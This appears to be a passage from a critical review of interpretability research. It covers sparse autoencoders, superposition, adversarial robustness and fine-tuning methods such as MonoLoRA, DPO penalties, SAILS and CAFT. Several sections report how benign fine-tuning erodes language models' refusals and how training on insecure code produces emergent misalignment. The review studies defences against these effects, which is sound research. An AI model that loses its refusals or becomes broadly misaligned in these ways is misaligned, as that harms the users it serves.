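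$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

and they divide $F$ by the number of neurons to measure superposition. In small image classifiers with only two classes to tell apart, adversarial training raised $F$ to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it lowered $F$ by up to 60%. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. Wider networks tended to gain effective concepts, and narrower ones tended to lose them.

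Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity defends against attacks by adding concepts, while one with too little capacity has to drop some. If so, the two ResNet18 results needn't conflict, because a network of the same size would have less spare capacity on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

But $F$ measures how evenly activity is spread over the latents, not how much their directions overlap. Four equally active latents give $F=4$. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, $F$ falls to 2.6, although the network still represents the same four concepts in the same directions. Even if superposition did rise, it could have made the network more vulnerable while other effects of the training outweighed that harm. The results are evidence against the idea that a network has to give up superposition to become robust,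 but they don't show that superposition is harmless.

### Class selectivity has opposite effects

Leavitt and Morcos studied the class selectivity of individual units. Lower selectivity made their networks more robust to corrupted images but less robust to adversarial attacks. As the attacks grew stronger, the less selective versions of ResNet18 and ResNet50 lost accuracy faster than the more selective ones. ResNet20 showed a similar pattern, except that its most selective versions were so inaccurate to begin with that any benefit was hard to see.

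Adversarial training, in turn, made units more class-selective, and stronger attacks during training raised selectivity further. The researchers tested whether selective networks seemed robust only because their gradients were of little use to the attacker, and found that this couldn't fully explain their robustness.

Spreading out class information helps with blur but hurts under attack because it dilutes isolated disturbances and amplifies coordinated ones. If a later layer reads a concept from 100 units with a weight of 0.1 each, as before, a corruption that shifts one unit by $s$ changes the reading by only $s/10$. But an attacker who can shift every unit by $s$ in the most harmful direction changes the reading by 100 × 0.1 × $s$ = 10$s$.

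Attackers change pixels rather than units, so this matters only if small pixel changes can push many units at once. Leavitt and Morcos offer two pieces of evidence that they can. In less selective networks, a unit's sensitivity to the input varied less from image to image, which gives an attacker more units that respond reliably. In early layers, attacks also changed activations in many more directions than ordinary corruptions did, and the number of directions was again higher in less selective networks. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that representations with more dimensions give an attacker more ways to influence the decision.

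This count covers all the test images, so it could be high because attacks on different images use different directions, even if each attack uses only a few. The explanation also seems to conflict with the vision transformer results, where using fewer dimensions increased interference. Both could be right if what matters is the number of concepts per dimension. Removing dimensions would then help a network that also represents fewer concepts, but hurt one that still represents them all. Leavitt and Morcos didn't count concepts, so their results can't be used to test this. Their results also don't show that polysemantic units caused the vulnerability, because a unit can have low class selectivity but a single meaning, such as "fur".

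These results do show that there are different kinds of robustness. The same change to a network made it better at handling blur and worse at resisting attacks. In the vision transformers, widening the last layer raised accuracy on corrupted images by 27 points and accuracy under attack by only 2. The two kinds of robustness don't always conflict, since Leavitt and Morcos cite training methods that improve both. But each has to be tested separately, and Leavitt and Morcos urge researchers to check that improving robustness to one kind of damage doesn't reduce robustness to another.

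## Do monosemantic updates protect a model during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model memorise the new examples or lose safeguards it learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues report that monosemantic training reduces both problems, and Yan and colleagues report that a decorrelation penalty improves tuning on people's preferences. The gains against memorisation are small but consistent. The evidence on safeguards is weaker, because monosemantic training helped a lot on one task according to one judge and made little difference otherwise.

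### Fine-tuning on fewer images

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their ordinary contrastive ResNet-18 on 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the training images in ImageNet-100, with 100 passes each time. They compared the standard cross-entropy loss with the non-negative version from their noisy-label experiment, which adds a ReLU:

| Share of training images | Standard, training accuracy | Non-negative, training accuracy | Standard, validation accuracy | Non-negative, validation accuracy |
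|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| 20% | 89.7 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| 50% | 89.7 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| 100% | 90.5 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 |

The non-negative network fits its training images less closely and classifies new images better, as we would expect from a regulariser. Its accuracy is 3.7 points higher than the standard network's with a tenth of the data (the paper's introduction says 3.9) and 0.5 points higher with all of it. Doubling the data from 10% to 20% raises the standard network's accuracy by 11.6 points, so adding the ReLU helps about as much as adding 25% more images. A tenth of the dataset is around 130 images per class, whereas "few-shot" learning usually means a handful.

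With 20% of the images, the ReLU raised semantic consistency from 2.1% to 18.4%, so the units did become more specific to classes. But it probably also gave the network an extra nonlinear layer. ResNet-18's own outputs are never negative, so a ReLU would leave them unchanged, and presumably it acts on the projector's outputs instead. Without it, the projector's last layer and the classifier are two consecutive linear steps, which can do no more than one.

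Dropout, stronger weight decay, a nonlinearity that doesn't make the outputs sparse, and a probe on the frozen network would all be useful comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues report none of them for small training sets. The probe beat fine-tuning when most labels were wrong.

### From LoRA to MonoLoRA

Language models have billions of weights, and a popular way to fine-tune them cheaply is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it. Zhang and colleagues write the layer's output for an input $x$ as

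$$y=W_0x+ABx$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is small (8 in these experiments). A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, as in Llama-2-7B, has 16.8 million weights, while its $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. After training, a developer can add $AB$ to $W_0$, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

MonoLoRA inserts a ReLU, written $\sigma$, at three points in the update:

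$$y=W_0x+\sigma\big(A\,\sigma(B\,\sigma(x))\big)$$

The non-negative values are meant to make the update sparse and its units more monosemantic, as in NCL. To see how MonoLoRA differs from LoRA, let $r=1$, $B=(1,\,1)$ and $A=(1,\,-1)^{\top}$. For the input $(2,-1)$, LoRA adds $(1,-1)$ to the output. MonoLoRA first replaces the −1 in the input with zero, so $B$ gives 2, $A$ turns this into $(2,-2)$, and the last ReLU leaves $(2,0)$. For the opposite input, $(-2,1)$, LoRA adds $(-1,1)$, but MonoLoRA adds $(1,0)$.

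A matrix gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so no matrix can reproduce what MonoLoRA does here. A developer therefore can't merge the update into $W_0$, and the model has to compute it separately every time it runs.

The example also shows that MonoLoRA's update can raise an output but never lower it, and that negative entries in the input have no effect on the update. These restrictions limit how fine-tuning can change the model, regardless of what its units represent.

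### Did MonoLoRA preserve safety training?

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from SST2, a dataset of reviews labelled positive or negative, and separately on 5,000 from Dolly, a dataset of varied instructions with written answers. Neither dataset is meant to teach harmful behaviour. They then gave the models prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and used two other models to judge the responses. ShieldGemma-9B scored four kinds of harm, and the table shows the average. Lower scores from either judge mean safer responses. The task score is accuracy for SST2 and overlap with a reference answer for Dolly.

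| Task | Model | ShieldGemma | Beavertails-7B | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Before tuning | 4.83 | 20.9 | 88.65 |
| SST2 | LoRA | 7.90 | 20.6 | 92.78 |
| SST2 | MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.0 | 94.84 |
| Dolly | Before tuning | 4.83 | 20.9 | 10.21 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 6.12 | 23.8 | 14.08 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.6 | 14.48 |

MonoLoRA performed slightly better than LoRA on both tasks, so any protection didn't come with worse task performance. On SST2, MonoLoRA's ShieldGemma score was less than half of LoRA's. On Dolly, the two scores were almost equal, and both fine-tuned models were less safe than the original.

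By contrast, the second judge's scores show no damage from LoRA on SST2. On Dolly, this judge's score rose by 2.9 points with LoRA and 1.7 with MonoLoRA. The researchers say they used 1,000 samples for inference, and this judge's scores are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be if they were percentages of 1,000 responses. If they are, the 1.2-point difference between the methods has a standard error of up to about 1.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

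The SST2 result is also odd because MonoLoRA scored lower than the original model, and preserving safety training shouldn't make a model safer than it was before. One possible reason is that SST2 teaches the model to answer only "positive" or "negative", and the researchers trained on it for 20 passes, compared with one for Dolly. A model that also gave one-word answers to harmful requests would look safe without having refused them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models refused.

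They also didn't measure whether the update's units had single meanings. They used sparsity as a proxy, and found that between 37% and 46% of the intermediate values were zero with MonoLoRA and none were with LoRA. But a ReLU would set about half of the values to zero even if they were random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The ReLU alone could therefore explain the sparsity, which is little evidence of what the units respond to. Each update also passes through only eight hidden units, so each unit probably has to represent several concepts on a dataset as varied as Dolly.

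The researchers also checked whether tuning on Dolly made the model forget general knowledge. Its average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.47 before tuning and stayed the same after tuning with either method, so there was no forgetting for MonoLoRA to prevent.

### How harmless examples weaken refusals

A later study used a harder test. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests:

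| Model | Before tuning | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Ordinary LoRA prevented the damage from fine-tuning on 100 examples without any attempt to make units monosemantic. It protected Llama much less with 5,000 examples, so that would be a good setting to test MonoLoRA.

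Guo and colleagues also tested whether the new examples damage safety by pulling shared weights in the wrong direction. If so, choosing examples that don't do this should prevent the damage. They compared the gradient from each Alpaca example with the gradient from harmful training data, and selected the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. After tuning on these, 52.7% of Llama's answers were still unsafe, compared with 76.2% after tuning on random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, this second method's examples did more damage than random ones (70.6% compared with 63.4%). Conflict between examples seems to explain some of the damage but not most of it.

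They argue instead that the model still detects harmful requests after tuning, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. In one test, copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the tuned model at the start of its answer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so copying its activations would transfer most of the behaviour wherever the damage had occurred.

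The speed of recovery is more convincing, because a model that had lost the concept of a harmful request would probably not recover so easily. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

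If this account is right, monosemantic units may not address the main problem. A network could have a unit that responds only to harmful requests and still stop refusing them if fine-tuning weakened the connection from that unit to refusal.

### Decorrelated preference optimisation

Yan and colleagues studied a kind of fine-tuning that is supposed to change a model's behaviour. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability before tuning, the loss is

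$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Widening the gap between the two logarithms always lowers the loss, however large the gap already is. With little data, the model can widen it by exploiting accidental differences between the answers.

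Yan and colleagues try to limit this overfitting by adding a penalty on correlated activations in one layer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.0001\,\lVert zz^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

Here $z$ contains the normalised activations, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of $zz^{\top}$ and the identity matrix $I$. The penalty decorrelates whatever the rows of $z$ represent, which could be inputs or units. The paper doesn't make clear which, but the researchers' measurements in Llama compared inputs.

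They tested the method on three tasks. In the toxicity task, the model has to continue a toxic sentence without being toxic. In the reframing task, it has to suggest a positive thought about a difficult situation. The sycophancy task rewards an answer that doesn't match the views in the user's profile. GPT-3.5 judged each output as a success or failure. The researchers also tried an L1 penalty, on the absolute size of activations:

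| Model | Task | DPO | L1 penalty | Decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
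| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

Decorrelation beats plain DPO in all nine comparisons. It also beats the L1 penalty in eight, and is slightly behind it on Llama-3's toxicity task. The gains over DPO are 6 to 13 points for the two Llama-2 models and average 3.8 points for Llama-3.

The test sets may be very small. The appendix doesn't give their sizes, but every toxicity score is a whole number, which would fit 100 prompts. Most of the sycophancy scores would fit 45 examples, and Llama-3's improvement from 13.3 to 17.8 would then mean eight successes instead of six. With 100 prompts, each of the two large toxicity gains would have a standard error of about 7 points, so neither is conclusive by itself. But the results point in the same direction across tasks and models, which makes it more likely that the penalty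 helps.

The benefit also depends on the layer. It was largest in the middle layers for toxicity and in the early layers for reframing. If the layer was chosen using the same test results, the gains in the table are partly due to that choice.

GPT-3.5 was instructed to count a refusal as a failure, so the toxicity score doesn't measure safety in the usual sense. Yan and colleagues note that the chat models often began their answers with an apology, which is why Llama-2-7B-Chat scores lower than the base model. Some of the chat model's gain from 30 to 43 may come from refusing less often, which would count as damage in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

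Some direct evidence suggests that the penalty reduces overfitting. During ordinary DPO, decorrelation between inputs rose quickly and then fell, and the penalty slowed this fall. The penalty also widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers on both training and evaluation data. The researchers say overfitting widens this gap on training data alone, so the wider gap on evaluation data suggests that the model learned something general.

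None of this requires monosemantic units, since decorrelated inputs can have any mixture of meanings in their units. There is also evidence that DPO works through many neurons at once rather than through a few units with clean meanings. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, 2024) measured how each neuron's change during DPO affected a direction associated with toxicity. Weaker activity in toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from several other groups of neurons, and many individual neurons changed in ways that increased toxicity.

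### Earlier decorrelation penalties

Decorrelation was a common training tool before anyone connected it with monosemanticity. DeCov, a penalty from 2015, reduces overfitting by pushing the covariance between different units in a hidden layer towards zero. Barlow Twins (2021) and VICReg (2022), which Yan and colleagues cite as precedents, use similar penalties to learn image representations without labels. Barlow Twins shows the network two altered copies of each image and computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between unit $i$ on one copy and unit $j$ on the other. Its loss is

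$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum makes each unit respond the same way to both copies, and the second stops different units from repeating each other's information. VICReg has separate terms for keeping the copies similar, keeping each unit's output varied and keeping the covariance between units low. Both methods prevent the network from giving every image the same representation. Neither depends on monosemantic units, since a unit can be uncorrelated with the others and still have several meanings. The gains from decorrelated preference optimisation may also come from a more varied representation that is harder to overfit.

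### Using SAEs to guide fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to find meaningful directions with an SAE and build the update from them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called SAILS in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. They record an SAE's latents on safe and unsafe responses, choose the latents whose average activation differs most between the two, and combine their directions into a small set of perpendicular ones. They use these as the starting values of LoRA's output matrix ($A$ in the formula above).

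The researchers used SAILS to teach models to refuse harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of safe responses rose from 57.6% to 99.6%, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA. SAILS outperformed LoRA by similar margins on Gemma-2-2B (96.8% compared with 87.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (99.2% compared with 92.0%). It also did better on harmful requests from a different source. These results show that SAE directions can help to instil safety training, but they don't show whether the improvement would survive later fine-tuning on something else.

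It is also unclear how much it matters that the directions are interpretable. Adding a penalty that held the model's activations more closely to the chosen directions throughout training lowered the share of safe responses on Gemma-2-2B from 96.8% to 95.2%. The main comparison also doesn't include a version of LoRA that starts from directions found without an SAE, such as the main directions in which safe and unsafe activations differ.

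The paper offers a theorem instead. Suppose that safety depends on $r$ concepts, whose directions span an $r$-dimensional space $S$. The theorem compares the SAE method with a simpler one that uses only the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe responses. If $P_S$ and $P_\delta$ are the projections onto $S$ and onto that difference, the simpler method's squared error is

$$\lVert P_\delta-P_S\rVert_F^2=1+r-2=r-1$$

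With ten concepts, the error is therefore 3 however much data there is, while the SAE's error can be as small as we like if its latents are monosemantic enough. The simpler method fails because it produces one direction where ten are needed, and it would have the same error if every unit in the original network were monosemantic. So the result doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that mixed units make the right directions hard to find. A fair comparison would let both methods choose ten directions.

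Other groups have used SAEs to reduce forgetting, which happens when learning a new task makes a model worse at earlier ones. *SAE-FD* (2026) attributes forgetting to interference between the representations of different tasks, and uses an SAE's latents because they should overlap less than the original units. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses an SAE to guide a penalty on activations, whereas many older methods restrict changes to the weights.

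SAEs could also help with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares about two million latents in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. It then takes the 1,000 whose activity fell most and changes their activity directly to test whether they affect the misbehaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking selected latents during fine-tuning. Its SAE stays frozen, so the latents keep the same definitions while the model changes.

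These methods use concepts more directly than MonoLoRA does, but they protect a model only if the chosen latents cover the behaviour that matters. A latent that responds to harmful requests in English might miss the same requests in French, just as the "living room" latent missed the French phrase. Researchers could test whether it helps for each latent to have a single meaning by applying the same restriction to an equal number of ordinary directions, chosen because they matter to the old task. If those directions protected the model equally well, the benefit would come from restricting the update in the right places and would not depend on each direction representing one concept.

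## Must a more interpretable representation perform worse?

Interpretability may reduce performance in one sense but not in another. Performance could mean how much information monosemantic units can hold in a network of a given size, how well they generalise from limited or faulty data, or whether people can use them to correct a model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the SAEs with the fewest active latents were less accurate than the original features on clean labels, but much more accurate when most labels were wrong.

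### Why concepts that occur together reward mixed units

Mencattini and colleagues study the first question in SAEs. They assume that each activation vector is the sum of the directions $v_\ell$ of the concepts present in the input. They then describe an SAE with three numbers. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, the distortion $D$ is the average squared reconstruction error, and the polysemanticity is

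$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\max_\ell\cos^2(\hat v_i,v_\ell)\right)$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $m$ is the number of latents. $P$ is 0 if every latent points along a single concept. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts adds ½ to the sum.

The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function gives the lowest rate that any SAE can achieve within set limits on the other two numbers:

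$$R^{*}(D_0,P_0)=\inf\{R : D\le D_0,\; P\le P_0\}$$

The main theorem is that tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower this rate. The same holds for the lowest distortion at a given rate. Both results follow almost directly from the definition, because a stricter limit rules out some SAEs and adds none. The theorem allows the increase to be zero, and for some data it is.

To find out how large the cost is, Mencattini and colleagues add some simplifying assumptions. Concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, and each latent represents one concept or an exact sum of several. Every monosemantic SAE then satisfies

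$$R+D=\text{average number of concepts present}$$

because each occurrence of a concept either activates a latent or adds to the error. Mixed latents can bring the total below this.

Suppose that 40% of images contain a dog, 30% contain a leash (always with a dog) and 50% contain a car, for an average of 1.2 concepts per image. With two latents, the best monosemantic SAE represents dogs and cars and leaves out leashes, so its rate is 0.9 and its distortion is 0.3. A mixed SAE could use one latent for "dog and leash" and one for "car". This lowers the rate to 0.8. It also lowers the distortion to 0.1, because the only errors are on the 10% of images that show a dog without a leash.

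A third latent doesn't remove the incentive. With one latent per concept, the distortion is zero and the rate is 1.2. If we replace the "leash" latent with a "dog and leash" latent, and let the "dog" latent fire only for dogs without a leash, the distortion is still zero but the rate falls to 0.9. This looks like feature absorption, since the "dog" latent no longer fires for most dogs.

The correlation between two concepts is a poor guide to whether merging them causes less distortion than leaving one out. If 10% of images contain a dog and 4% contain a leash, always with a dog, the correlation is about 0.61. But dogs appear without a leash more often than with one, so merging the two concepts gives a distortion of 0.06, compared with 0.04 for leaving out leashes. Two independent concepts that each appear in 60% of images have no correlation, yet merging them gives a distortion of 0.48, compared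 with 0.6 for leaving one out.

This is compatible with the theory of superposition, which concerns a different kind of mixing. In superposition, a network can store dogs and tax law in overlapping directions because they rarely occur together, so the overlap seldom matters. An SAE merges dogs and leashes, which often occur together, because one active latent can then describe both.

The researchers also trained SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions and found the same trade-offs, even though 20 directions can't all be perpendicular in that space. However, their theory measures how compactly an SAE describes activations, not task performance. With more active latents, an SAE can have monosemantic latents and still reconstruct the activations just as accurately.

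### Superposition and the width of a network

A network trained to keep its concepts separate has a harder task because it must fit them within its own width. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the resulting drop in performance in toy networks that compress many concepts into $m$ dimensions and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay, while keeping the data and the width the same.

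With little superposition, a network keeps the most common concepts and drops the rest, and its loss depends on how often the dropped ones appear. If the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the network's width. For $\alpha=1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

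With strong superposition, the network represents all the concepts, and the loss comes mainly from overlaps between their directions. The average squared overlap between many well-spread directions in $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$, so doubling the width $m$ halves the loss. This relationship held for a wide range of concept frequencies. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

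Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a concept. The part of the loss that depends on width $m$ fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the toy model's prediction. They suggest that encouraging superposition could help smaller models match larger ones.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from the toy experiment. The vectors for 50,000 tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, so every model in the comparison has superposition. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth affects the loss. Still, the toy result is a good reason to expect a network of fixed width to perform worse if training forces it to give each concept its own unit. An SAE applied to a finished network avoids that drop in performance.

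### Paying with size instead of accuracy

A larger network may be able to have more interpretable units without performing worse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could do simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

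A sparse model needed about a sixteenth as many connections for these tasks as an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss. Some, but not all, of the neurons involved had exactly one meaning across the training data. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. When the researchers instead widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both interpretability and loss improved.

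This comparison matches the models on loss but not on training compute. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

Mixture-of-experts models, whose router sends each token to only a few of the experts, might offer a compromise that gives up less performance, since developers already use them for efficiency. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with the corresponding dense layers of ordinary language models. Across 12 models, they trained probes on as few as one neuron to detect 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text.

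Single neurons in experts often detected a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense layers did clearly worse. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time tended to do better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, beat Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

Herbst and colleagues mostly matched models by the number of parameters active for each token, so the mixture-of-experts models had more parameters in total. To check whether this explained the result, they compared OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters with 1 billion active, with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE was still more interpretable. Neither comparison matches models by accuracy on language tasks, but developers choose mixture-of-experts models because they perform well for the compute they use, so interpretability doesn't seem to require worse performance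 here.

But the probes may exaggerate the difference. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router did part of the detection. They also reported only the best expert in the best layer, after searching many experts. They balanced positive and negative examples before the router filtered them. If they didn't balance them again afterward, a probe that always predicted "positive" could get an F1 score of 0.95 on an expert that received 90% positive examples. The test also can't rule out that a neuron has other meanings.

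SAEs can also be improved without enlarging them. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores units on how well they reconstruct activations and on whether their directions stay distinguishable when several are active. To pass the second test with $K$ units active at once, every pair of directions must overlap by less than $1/(2K-1)$. On Gemma-2-2B with Wikipedia text, an SAE with learned positive and negative thresholds scored 97 out of 100 for reconstruction and nearly 100 for distinguishability, compared with 75 and 86 for a standard ReLU SAE.

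Many SAEs therefore don't yet face an unavoidable trade-off between these two goals. But distinguishable directions are necessary, not sufficient, for each latent to have a single meaning. The test is also strict for SAEs that always activate the same number of latents. With 50 active, as in the main comparison, it requires overlaps below 1/99.

### Better predictions from the same network

Results on the second question, about generalisation, are mixed. SAE probes did no better than ordinary probes on average in language models, and some image classifiers became more accurate when their units were less class-selective. Most of these experiments changed both the amount of information in the units and how it was arranged. An experiment with an image classifier called MonoQPM comes closer to separating the two.

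*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on QPM, a classifier whose last layer people can read directly. Each class has up to five features, and its score is their sum. But a feature can mix unrelated classes. In a network trained on both birds and cars, one feature might support several kinds of gull and several sports cars, so a picture of a gull would also raise the scores of those cars.

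MonoQPM splits each feature into concepts by clustering the network's internal activations on training images, then assigns each class the concepts that match it. For a new image, it finds the highest-scoring class among those that use the feature, keeps the concepts assigned to that class and switches off the others. In the example, the feature still contributes to the scores of the gulls but not the sports cars. The network stays frozen and the method is designed to preserve its top-scoring class, so splitting can't improve ordinary accuracy.

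The benefit appears when the classifier has to give a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled images to decide how many classes to list so that the correct one is included with a chosen probability. A good classifier needs only short lists. On ImageNet, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage with lists 66% as long as QPM's. The table shows "fuzziness", which adds up how plausible the wrong classes seem under the same method (lower is better):

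| Dataset | QPM | MonoQPM | Original dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.75 | 1.97 | 2.05 |
| Cars | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| Birds and cars together | 3.82 | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| ImageNet | 20.46 | 16.45 | 5.49 |

On the three smaller datasets, the interpretable classifier did slightly better than the dense network it came from. On ImageNet, it recovered only about a quarter of what QPM had lost. The conformal method used in the table is also very sensitive to small scores for unlikely classes, which splitting removes. With another conformal method, fuzziness on ImageNet fell by only 4%, from 9.73 to 9.33.

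This is fairly direct evidence that mixed features cause interference, and that removing it can help. In the combined dataset, the method separated birds from cars perfectly without being given that distinction. But a simple baseline that splits every feature into two groups of similar classes, on average, got most of the same benefit on ImageNet (17.03). Norrenbrock and colleagues didn't test wrong labels or shifted data, so we don't know whether the improvement would extend to them.

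### Correcting a model through its units

Interpretable units can also improve generalisation by letting a person remove information the model shouldn't use. The clearest example is SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so classifying by gender fit the labels as well as classifying by profession.

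The researchers found 67 SAE latents that contributed to the classifier's answers. They inspected each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
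| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Accuracy on gender" is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The "worst group" is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only input is how closely each biography matches a list of concepts.

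Without using any balanced labels, SHIFT nearly matched the classifier trained on balanced data. It relied instead on people, who knew that gender shouldn't matter and could recognise it in the latents. They couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none were interpretable. Removing neurons chosen with balanced labels still worked much worse than SHIFT.

The latents weren't robust by themselves, since the classifier relied heavily on the gender latents before the edit. This kind of benefit is therefore compatible with Kantamneni and colleagues' results, because they edited their probes to remove unwanted concepts only in a few pruning tests. The example is also unusually simple, with a tiny model, two professions and an obvious unwanted cue. A follow-up, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), reports that SAEs specialised in the subject removed the gender cue better than a general SAE, but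 the latents were chosen using balanced data instead of human judgement.

Casademunt and colleagues brought the idea into training in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). It removes chosen directions from a model's activations while the model learns, so that it can't come to depend on them. One version takes the directions from an SAE, and another uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation. They tested whether this could prevent emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, list the results beside those of their own method, GRASP:

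| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with SAE latents | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT with PCA directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

A higher number in the last column means the model learned more from its training data; the untuned model scored 39.9%. SAE latents removed less than half of the misalignment, while PCA directions removed most of it but reduced task performance slightly more. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original study, so small differences between the methods may reflect its set-up.

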